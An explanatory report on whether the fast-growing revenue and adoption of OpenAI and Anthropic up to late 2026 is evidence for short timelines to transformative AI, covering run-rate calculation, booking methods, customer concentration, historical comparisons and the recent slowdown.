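# AI revenue growth and adoption as evidence for short timelines to transformative AI

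## The argument from revenue and adoption, and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, usually expressed as a probability distribution over years. This report is mainly about timelines to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. A short timeline puts one or both of these a few years away.

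Forecasters have argued for short timelines based on the growth of computing power, comparisons with the human brain, and test scores. More recently, some have also cited how fast AI companies' revenue is growing and how fast people and firms are adopting their products.

1. The revenue of the leading AI companies multiplies each year.
2. At some level of revenue, AI must be doing a large share of the world's work, since nobody would pay that much for anything less.
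3. On the present trend, revenue reaches that level within a few years.
4. So transformative AI is probably near.

The argument mainly concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general models. Outsiders can tell how much of their revenue comes from AI, which is hard to do for a conglomerate like Google.

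Premise 1 is a statement about the past and has good support. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and had grown another 3.5 times by August 2026. Premise 3 projects that growth into the future, and much of the disagreement is about whether doing so is justified. Premise 2 concerns what a given amount of revenue would imply about the technology, whether or not revenue keeps growing, so a person could accept it while expecting sales to level off next year.

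Adoption affects revenue because revenue is the number of customers multiplied by the average amount each one spends. Sales can rise because more firms start buying a product that was already available, or because the product can do new things. The first process is diffusion, the spread of an existing technology, and it slows once most of the likely buyers have bought. New abilities, however, may each open a new market. You and Bye think both processes have played a key role so far. They consider it unsettled whether each step up in capability starts its own adoption curve or the market for frontier AI as a whole fills up.

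### How a frontier developer earns money

The best-known product is the chat assistant, a program that people can ask in ordinary language to answer questions, draft letters, or explain documents. OpenAI launched its chat assistant, ChatGPT, as a research preview. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the company's finance chief, describes students using ChatGPT for homework, parents using it to plan trips, and patients using it to prepare for doctor's appointments.

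A coding agent works with less supervision. The user sets a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs it, checks the errors and tries again. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs from a command line or inside a code editor.

Customers pay for these products in two main ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price; InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists $20 for Claude Pro and $100 to $200 for Claude Max. Developers and larger businesses mostly pay for metered use. They connect their own software to the model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and pay for each token, the small unit of text in which the companies measure use. Techzine's *OpenAI points to revenue growth to dispel doubts about the company* likens this to cloud computing, where customers pay for the computing they consume.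 According to InterCapital, metered use is Anthropic's largest sales channel and requires no minimum commitment, though some businesses sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity. Anthropic calculates its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) separately for metered sales and subscriptions, then adds the two, according to a Reuters column quoted by Willison (2026).

Billing by the token explains much of why coding agents contribute so much to revenue. An agent that reads a dozen files, writes a fix and retries it several times uses many more tokens than a person asking one question, so revenue can grow without new customers. Rolfes, the analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, names Claude Code as the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth, with a run rate above $2.5 billion by February 2026, and says customers are deploying more agents to complete more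 steps.

Some of the money comes through intermediaries. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to businesses and also sell them access to AI models. All three resell Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), which describes the registration document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing. Microsoft holds resale rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic account for such sales differently, which makes their revenues harder to compare.

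Advertising is the newest source of revenue and so far a small one. OpenAI has added advertisements to ChatGPT, and in January 2026 Friar defended them as a way to bring AI to people who can't pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). Sacra estimates that by August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, when OpenAI's total revenue was running above $40 billion. Anthropic sells no advertising. Advertising fits the argument poorly because advertisers pay for users' attention, whereas premise 2 needs buyers who pay for work the AI does. This hardly matters while advertising is about a fortieth of OpenAI's sales, but it would matter if that share grew to a third.

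### Exponential growth and the size of the world economy

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Suppose a company has revenue of $1 billion and triples it every year. Its annual revenue, in billions of dollars, is 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243. A second company also starts at $1 billion but adds $2 billion a year, so its revenue is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11. Both have revenue of $3 billion after one year, but after five years the first has about 22 times as much as the second.

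On an ordinary graph, the tripling company's revenue looks almost flat for several years and then shoots upward, which makes it hard to judge whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic (log) scale, on which equal heights represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 3 is as tall as the step from 81 to 243. If revenue starts at R₀ and has a growth multiple of g per year, then after t years it is R₀ × gᵗ, and its logarithm is log R₀ + t × log g, which is a straight line with slope log g. When the line begins to flatten, the growth multiple is falling, even though revenue may still be rising by record amounts.

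You and Bye plot the two companies this way, and their combined line gets steeper between the start of 2024 and August 2026. They add that growth within 2026 may already have begun to slow, but that the reported figures are too rough to settle it. Premise 3 more or less extends a straight line on this kind of plot.

Gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries, is the natural level to extend the revenue trend towards. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts it at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, at market exchange rates. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $80 billion in October 2026, by Sacra's figures, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. Together, these are roughly one thousandth of gross world product.

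A quantity that triples every year covers a thousandfold gap in a little over six years. World GDP grows slowly in the meantime, with the two IMF figures about 7 percent apart. A similar calculation by You and Bye gives about six years, though they warn that it is very naive. One reason for caution is that revenue and GDP measure different things. A company's revenue is the full price its customers pay, while GDP counts value added, which excludes what firms buy from one another to make their products. A trillion dollars of AI sales would therefore not add a trillion dollars to world output, so the comparison gives little more than a sense of scale.

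### Three claims about revenue

People who cite AI revenue in arguments about timelines may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim is that revenue measures how useful AI is today. You and Bye call it a "real-world handle" on usefulness. Customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models by August 2026, presumably because they got something for it. This claim needs no forecast and is hard to dispute as a rough statement, though it is only rough because prices can change when usefulness does not. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026 amid new models and aggressive price cuts. A price cut reduces what the company collects for a task without making the task less useful to the customer.

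AI's present usefulness is also compatible with very different futures. You and Bye imagine that the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion a year and that AI capabilities then freeze in August 2027. They expect that AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry through diffusion alone, which would be less than 1 percent of gross world product.

Treating revenue as a trend to extrapolate is a much bolder step. It assumes that growth will continue, and there is strong reason to doubt that, because technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely keep doubling every year. OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken that pattern by a wide margin. This could mean that the pattern doesn't apply to AI, or that their growth spurt is overdue to end, and the latest figures are consistent with either. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent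 in the third quarter of 2026, far slower than in the second, but four such quarters in a row would still multiply sales more than fourfold. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October or November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two months without growth are too few to show that the trend has ended, though a year without growth would be a serious problem for premise 3.

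A third claim is that revenue helps to cause AI progress as well as reflecting it, because it pays for chips and researchers. In *The work now within reach*, Friar presents this as OpenAI's business model, in which revenue from growing use funds the next generation of research and infrastructure. You and Bye describe a compute feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better AI. This loop is the closest thing to a mechanism for the trend, since it offers a reason why growth might sustain itself.

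Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says growth in "revenue and funding" has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing faster than the world as a whole. At Anthropic, much more of that money has come from funding than from revenue. By the filing's figures, as Rijo gives them, Anthropic's revenue from 2023 to mid-2026 was about $21 billion. By mid-2026 the company had raised $141 billion in total. So far, then, sales have contributed to the loop mostly by persuading investors that more sales will follow. This is changing, as Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 251 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

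The loop could also run in reverse. Anthropic has committed to paying for computing years ahead, while its customers can leave whenever they like. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) treats this mismatch as central to the case for worry. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. If demand slowed, payments that now fund expansion would reduce the money left for research. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as basing the core business plan on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. On that reading, the company is betting on something close to the argument's conclusion, which is evidence of what its management expects but fairly weak evidence that they are right.

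### Why forecasters want a measure in money

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, are the usual measure of AI progress. They have two well-known faults. First, developers can train their models towards the test, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data, so that scores rise faster than ability. Second, it is unclear what score would be enough, since even full marks on a programming test don't show that a model could do a programmer's job.

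The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, ran into the second fault even though it used a better measure than most. It wanted to forecast when AI would reach the level it calls an Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. It relied on time horizons, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. But the group could not say what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

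Revenue seems to do better on both counts. A customer who pays by the token sees the results and can stop the same day, so continued spending is evidence that the customer finds the product worth the price. This evidence is imperfect, because a firm may pay for a year out of curiosity or fear of falling behind its competitors, and later find that it got little in return. Still, training a model for a benchmark can raise its score, but is much less likely to produce $10 billion of sales in a quarter.

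It is unclear how much revenue would indicate that AI had become transformative. The size of the world economy gives revenue a natural reference point, which exams lack, but AI would presumably become transformative well before its sales approached that size, and nobody knows how long before. The AI Futures Project has to guess the revenue at which an Automated Coder would exist. Partly for that reason, it gives more weight to coding uplift, its estimate of how much AI speeds up software engineers inside the AI companies.

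Supporters of the argument qualify it. The AI Futures Project now uses revenue as one of its three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, but it assumes that growth will soon fall below the tenfold a year Anthropic has achieved. At Epoch AI, You and Bye say that extending the curve to the size of the world economy is "not really a reasonable forecast", yet they regard every further year of such growth as important evidence that AI is on a different path from earlier technologies. Critics reject the inference altogether. They argue that a sales curve doesn't explain why growth should continue, and that anyone who answers that AGI will sustain it has assumed the conclusion the curve was supposed to support.

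## What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month of the year. By the end of November 2026, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Anthropic has overtaken it, with revenue running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026.

OpenAI is still a private company and doesn't publish full accounts, so its figures come from executives' statements and leaks to the press. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) collects them up to August 2025, and You and Bye give the figures for 2022 and August 2026. The most recent figures are from Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report that cites anonymous sources.

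Anthropic's later revenue figures are generally better sourced than its earlier ones. InterCapital gives the figure for January 2024, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives the one for July 2025. The February 2026 figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of a funding round that month. Willison (2026) quotes the April and May figures from the company's announcements. The table uses You and Bye for the ends of 2024 and 2025 and for July 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, takes the October figure from Anthropic's amended share filing and calculates September's from it.

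| Date | OpenAI (run rate, except 2022) | Anthropic (run rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28 million (revenue for the full year) | – |
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $87 million (January 2024) |
| End of 2024 | – | $1 billion |
| July–August 2025 | $13 billion | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | – | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | – | $14 billion |
| Early April 2026 | – | over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | – | over $47 billion |
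| End of July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | about $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | – | about $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | – |

While sales are growing, recognized revenue is lower than the run rate, because it covers a whole past period and the run rate is based only on the end of it. Anthropic's recognized revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times that of 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). That was about half the company's run rate at the end of the year.

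The share filing also made it possible to track Anthropic's results by quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, lists the 2026 quarters and the totals for all of 2025 and for the first nine months of that year. Morningstar gives the second quarter of 2025, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third. The first and fourth quarters follow by subtraction. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

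| Quarter | Anthropic, recognized revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | – |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Much less information is available for OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that the company told investors its revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter, which would put second-quarter revenue a little under $7 billion. Anthropic's lead is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

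### ChatGPT and the growth of 2023

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold access to its language model GPT-3, which You and Bye describe as a niche product earning at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, followed by the stronger model GPT-4. Its annualized revenue grew more than tenfold during 2023, passing $1 billion. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024.

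Epoch AI tested whether this was a real change of pace or just noise in the reports. It fitted two models to OpenAI's run rates. One assumes a constant growth rate, which gives a single straight line on a log scale. The other allows the line to bend once. A bent line will always fit at least as well, since it has more parameters to adjust, so Epoch AI compared the two using the Bayesian Information Criterion:

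BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, meaning how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. Each extra parameter adds ln n to the score, so the bend has to improve the fit enough to offset that increase.

The bent line fit the data best, with the bend at the end of 2023. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8 times a year before the bend (90 percent interval 9.5 to 20) and 3.2 times a year after it (3.0 to 3.4). The first interval is wide partly because it rests on only ten months of data.

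The later rate predicted OpenAI's revenue well for about a year after Epoch AI published it in October 2025. At 3.2 times a year, revenue would have grown from $13 billion at the start of August 2025 to about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, almost exactly what OpenAI reportedly had. OpenAI's revenue therefore stayed close to one exponential curve for nearly three years.

### Coding agents and the growth of 2026

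Anthropic's revenue grew less steadily. Its quarterly growth rate fell through 2025, from 109 percent to 76 and then 48, but revenue more than doubled in each of the next two quarters.

You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The dates fit this fairly well. According to Sacra, Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI launched its competing Codex tools in April and May. Developers could therefore buy coding agents for most of a year before the surge began, which suggests that better models mattered more than the launch of the products. But slower causes could produce the same timing. For example, companies may have spent 2025 testing the tools and bought in bulk when their new budgets began in January.

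Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also attributes the rise from $9 billion to $47 billion mainly to Claude Code and adoption by large organizations. Anthropic's sales mix is consistent with this. According to Sacra, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from metered use in the first nine months of 2026, or 79 percent of revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions.

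Anthropic's run rate rose a little more than threefold in the first quarter of 2026. InterCapital reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" that quarter. He was presumably quoting an annual rate, since tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth.

ChatGPT brought one year of explosive growth, then much slower growth, and You and Bye think coding agents could do the same. They say long growth curves are often stacks of S-curves, in which sales of each new kind of product rise slowly, then quickly, then level off as its market fills. On this view, future growth depends on how many more such products are still to come. Their examples are agents that can take on large projects and agents that automate office work outside programming. The revenue record contains only two such surges, too few to test this view.

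### The two companies together

When a business moves its spending from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's revenue grows but total spending on AI does not, so You and Bye combine the two companies' revenue. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. It grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and 3.5 in 2026 through August, an annualized pace of 7.5 for 2026.

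Growth within 2026 was uneven. You and Bye put the combined figure at about $55 billion at the end of March, so it nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. At the 2025 pace, doubling took more than five months.

With Anthropic at $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI flat at about $50 billion, the total was roughly $131 billion, or 4.4 times the figure at the start of the year. Even if neither company grew in the last two months of 2026, the year's multiple would almost match that of 2025, from a base more than four times as large. The pace of 7.5 has certainly not lasted, but almost no company of this size has grown as fast as the two did in 2025.

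### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's filing also gives the first detailed breakdown of its customers by spending. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September 2026. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. A year earlier, according to Ehsan, just over 950 customers had passed $100,000.

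According to Sacra's figures, these large customers accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of the year's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro.

Spending is also concentrated among the large customers. The five biggest generated about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $8 billion, although none accounted for more than 10 percent. Their share seems to be shrinking, since it was 21 percent in the third quarter. Still, the decisions of five buyers can noticeably change a revenue figure that forecasters treat as a measure of worldwide demand.

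In the filing, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend, as a group, about nine times as much as they did then. The calculation includes customers who left, as spending nothing, and excludes new customers. In June, PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyzes private companies, had estimated 140 percent, with an upper bound of 170 percent.

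Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure covers roughly the same customers and period, about three quarters of current revenue comes from customers who were already paying in autumn 2025. Their increased spending also explains much of the jump in the number of large customers. A firm that used to spend $12,000 a year and now spends nine times as much would be above $100,000, and would join the count without being a new customer.

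This ninefold rise among existing customers is better evidence for short timelines than a rush of new customers would be. First-time buyers may be acting on publicity, but existing customers had a year to find out whether the product was any good. The rise is less impressive for a customer that began with a small trial, though, and many of Anthropic's customers in autumn 2025 had probably only just started. The figure could also reflect either programmers who each delegate nine times as much work or a firm that gave the same tool to nine times as many programmers. Growth of the second kind stops when everyone at the firm has the tool.

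### Comparison with earlier companies

You and Bye write that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. They also quote a claim from the newsletter Exponential View that growth at traditional software companies spikes, then flattens within a year or two of the company finding a market. The annual reports of four companies known for very fast growth show roughly what is normal for such companies.

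| Company | Year of fast growth | Revenue before and after | Growth multiple | Multiple in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2003 | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Zoom | Year to January 2021 | $0.6 billion to $2.7 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Moderna | 2021 | $0.8 billion to $18.5 billion | 23 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2024 | $27 billion to $61 billion | 2.3 | 2.1 |
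| Anthropic | 2025 | $0.4 billion to $4.6 billion | 12 | over 7, after nine months |

Moderna grew faster in 2021 than Anthropic did in 2025, and from a larger base. But in the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic earned more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025, while none of the other four grew more than 2.2 times in the second year.

Moderna's revenue grew steeply because it sold a vaccine to governments during a pandemic, and it fell by almost two thirds in 2023, when the emergency passed. Zoom's growth also depended on the pandemic and slowed sharply as it eased. Google's growth lasted much longer because people kept searching the web and advertisers kept paying to reach them. An observer could not have told which of these paths a company was on from a single year of fast revenue growth without some knowledge of why customers were buying.

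Nvidia is the closest match for size. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, whereas Nvidia's revenue a little more than doubled from $27 billion. But Nvidia is a poor independent comparison, since most of its growth came from selling chips for AI. Its record shows that more than one company has grown exceptionally fast in the AI boom, but it is little help in predicting how such booms end.

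### The slowdown of late 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, growth would have been about 52 percent.

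Mowshowitz gives more weight to model quality, saying that customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. The Information's report fits this explanation, describing OpenAI's third quarter as a rebound that came with demand for its newer models. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

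The run rates give this expectation some support. Anthropic's rose 9 percent in August and September combined, from $65 billion to $71 billion, and then 14 percent in October alone. If October's pace lasted, revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year. But a run rate is based on only about four weeks of use, so a single good month could explain the jump.

Anthropic's growth has also slowed before and then recovered. Growth of 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026 is almost identical to the 48 percent of the fourth quarter of 2025, which came just before the fastest growth in the company's history. That recovery depended on a new generation of coding agents, though, and nothing in the accounts indicates whether another such advance is coming.

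Anthropic tells investors to expect slower growth. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes its prospectus: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Companies selling shares routinely include such warnings, so this one is weak evidence of trouble. Growth will almost certainly slow anyway, because three more years at the latest annual rate of 1,127 percent would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $125 trillion, roughly equal to gross world product.

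OpenAI's stall is more recent and harder to explain. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20 percent below its internal target. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.2 times a year, it would have reached about $61 billion by then. Forlini attributes at least part of the stall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which one early tester advised against choosing over Claude Opus 5.5 for coding. Forlini also mentions competition from Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon. But both models came out in November, so neither can explain why October was flat as well.

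OpenAI disputes that it is running out of customers. It told Forlini that its run-rate revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly. If so, and if total revenue then stopped rising, either business revenue stopped growing too or revenue from another source fell. OpenAI hasn't published the breakdown that would show which.

Some of the missing growth may have gone to Anthropic. Sacra notes that many companies use both developers' models and shift work between them as each releases a better one. Spending can also move for other reasons. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model budget to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Such switching cancels out in the combined figure, which rose from about $121 billion at the end of September to $131 billion at the end of October. That is 8 percent in a month, or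 a pace of about 2.6 times a year, slower than in 2024 or 2025. The estimate is fragile, because if OpenAI's "roughly" $50 billion had in fact grown by $2 billion in October, the pace would be back above three times a year.

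## How run-rate and bookings figures are made and how reliable they are

Most of the revenue figures that forecasters use are run rates, which the companies calculate themselves and outsiders can rarely check.

To calculate its run rate, a company chooses a recent period, such as a month, and scales its sales in that period to a full year. A company that sold $100 million of services in June has a run rate of $1.2 billion. The company must also decide which sales to count.

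Subscription revenue is the easiest to annualize, since the price is fixed and many customers renew. Metered use can change from day to day, so one month's revenue is a much weaker guide to the year. Prepaid credits can badly distort the run rate. Suppose a customer buys $12,000 of credits in June and uses them evenly over twelve months. Counting the purchase as June revenue adds $144,000 to the run rate, while counting only the credits used that month adds $12,000. A one-off deal, such as a fee for a custom project, should arguably be left out, because multiplying it by twelve adds eleven payments that nobody has agreed to make.

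Run rate isn't an accounting measure, so accounting rules don't settle these questions. Reporters often call run rate annual recurring revenue (ARR), but that term properly covers only subscriptions and contracts that the company expects to continue. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without any long-term commitment and so doesn't fit that definition, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

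### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic defines its run rate in its prospectus. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, gives the definition, which amounts to:

run rate = 13 × U + 12 × S

Here U is the usage fees from the past 28 days and S is one month of subscription fees. The Reuters column that Willison quotes gave the same formula in May 2026, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic therefore seems to have used the same method at least from May to October, so its figures for those months should be comparable.

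A 28-day window has some advantages over a calendar month. Thirteen windows make 364 days, so multiplying one window's revenue by 13 covers almost exactly a year. Each window also contains four of each day of the week, which matters for a product that people use mostly at work. With calendar months, a company whose daily sales never changed would appear to grow by 11 percent between February and March because March has three more days.

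The window is still short, though, so a good month has a large effect. Suppose a small developer has metered sales of $10 million a day and subscriptions of $50 million a month. Its run rate is 13 × $280 million plus 12 × $50 million, or $4.24 billion. One customer's project then adds $2 million a day in metered sales for four weeks. By the end of the project, the developer has earned an extra $56 million, and its run rate has risen by $728 million, or 17 percent, to $4.97 billion. Its revenue for the quarter rises by only 5 percent, and four weeks after the project ends, the run rate is back to $4.24 billion.

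Something similar may have happened at Anthropic on a larger scale. Willison (2026) relays an anonymous account, reported by Axios, of a company that forgot to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses and spent half a billion dollars in a month. He points out that this would add $6 billion to an annualized figure. That is about 13 percent of the $47 billion run rate Anthropic announced in May, though nobody has shown that the spending fell within the period used to calculate that run rate.

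The same doubt applies to the $10 billion jump in Anthropic's run rate in October. If all of it came from metered use, it required only about $770 million of extra sales in four weeks. Anthropic's five biggest customers had been spending a combined $900 million or so a month, so a burst of activity at a few large firms could explain much of the jump, though broad growth could explain it equally well.

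Anthropic warns that the figure comes from internal data that no outside party has verified, and that actual revenue may differ materially (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). According to Ehsan, Anthropic also warns that the figure can rise or fall with holidays and can include money from customers the company later finds to have broken its usage policies.

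OpenAI's method is less clear. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company takes its earnings from active subscriptions over a period such as a month or a quarter and adds a projection of yearly use based on recent data. The choice of period matters a great deal for a fast-growing company because a three-month average lags further behind current sales than a one-month average.

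### Checking the run rates against the accounts

Anthropic's share filing made it possible to test the company's earlier run-rate announcements. If the announced run rates were accurate, their average over a quarter should be close to four times that quarter's recognized revenue. The averages below assume that the run rate grew at a constant percentage rate between announcements and passed $47 billion in mid-May.

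| Quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue × 4 | Run rates announced or reported | Approximate average run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $18.9 billion | $9 billion at the start, $14 billion in February, over $30 billion in early April | $16 billion |
| Second | $46.2 billion | over $30 billion in early April, over $47 billion in May | $45 billion |
| Third | $67.8 billion | $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September | $66 billion |

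In all three quarters, the figures in the accounts are slightly higher than the run rates. This is expected for a growing company, because a 28-day total reflects average sales over the past four weeks and so lags current sales by about two weeks. The difference is largest in the first quarter, when sales were growing fastest.

The figures for the end of September are also consistent. The run rate was then about 5 percent higher than the third quarter's annualized revenue, because the middle of the 28-day window falls about a month after the middle of the quarter and the run rate had been growing 4 to 5 percent a month. October's $81 billion is well above the third quarter's $68 billion mainly because it describes a later period.

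The only large gap between the run rate and the audited accounts is between the run rate at the end of 2025 and revenue for that year, and it comes from growth during the year. In June, before the accounts were public, Futurum predicted that the gap between the run rate and the audited accounts would probably be the most discussed line in the filing.

The match is good evidence that Anthropic's run rates in 2026 weren't inflated by more than a few percent for any length of time. It isn't fully independent evidence, because the run rates and the accounts both depend on the company's own records of what it charged. The 2026 quarters are also unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has judged its accuracy.

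A three-month total is also too coarse to reveal one unusual month, so the October figure remains untested until Anthropic reports its fourth quarter. If the $81 billion figure was accurate and growth then stopped, revenue for the quarter should be about $20 billion. A much lower total would mean October was a spike.

Some people doubted that Anthropic's figures were real. According to Willison, Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of AI companies' finances, was extremely skeptical of the $30 billion run rate announced in April. Willison replied that Anthropic published such figures when it announced new funding, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. He also thought the company was unlikely to lie when its share filing would soon reveal the real numbers.

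The accounts have largely settled this dispute in Willison's favor. A run rate of $30 billion means sales of $2.5 billion a month, and Anthropic averaged almost $3.9 billion a month over the following quarter. A run rate doesn't show whether Anthropic sold those tokens at a profit.

Fraud law gives a company a strong reason not to invent sales, but a weaker reason not to choose a flattering period or announce its figure after an unusually good month. It also applies only to figures that the company itself gives to investors. Many of the reported numbers come from leaks, and these can be badly wrong without anyone having committed fraud.

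### Gross and net booking

When a cloud company resells a developer's model, the developer can record the sale in two ways. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, and Amazon keeps $16. Under gross booking, Anthropic records revenue of $100 and an expense of $16. Under net booking, it would record revenue of $84 and no expense. It keeps $84 either way, but its reported revenue is 19 percent higher under gross booking.

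Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reports that OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, while Anthropic books such sales gross. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills cites, says the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

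The difference matters because much of Anthropic's revenue comes through partners. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report, puts partner sales at half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and the partners' cut at about 16 percent of those sales. Net booking would therefore have reduced Anthropic's revenue that year by about 8 percent.

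### OpenAI's $70 billion

On September 29, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70 percent since the start of the third quarter (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). This suggested that OpenAI had almost caught up with Anthropic. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's figure for the end of September was approaching $50 billion.

OpenAI's sales hadn't fallen by $20 billion. In a later article, Mills explains that the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue, because investors wanted a figure calculated the way Anthropic calculates its own. On this account, the extra $20 billion is what customers were paying for OpenAI's models through partners, beyond what OpenAI recorded.

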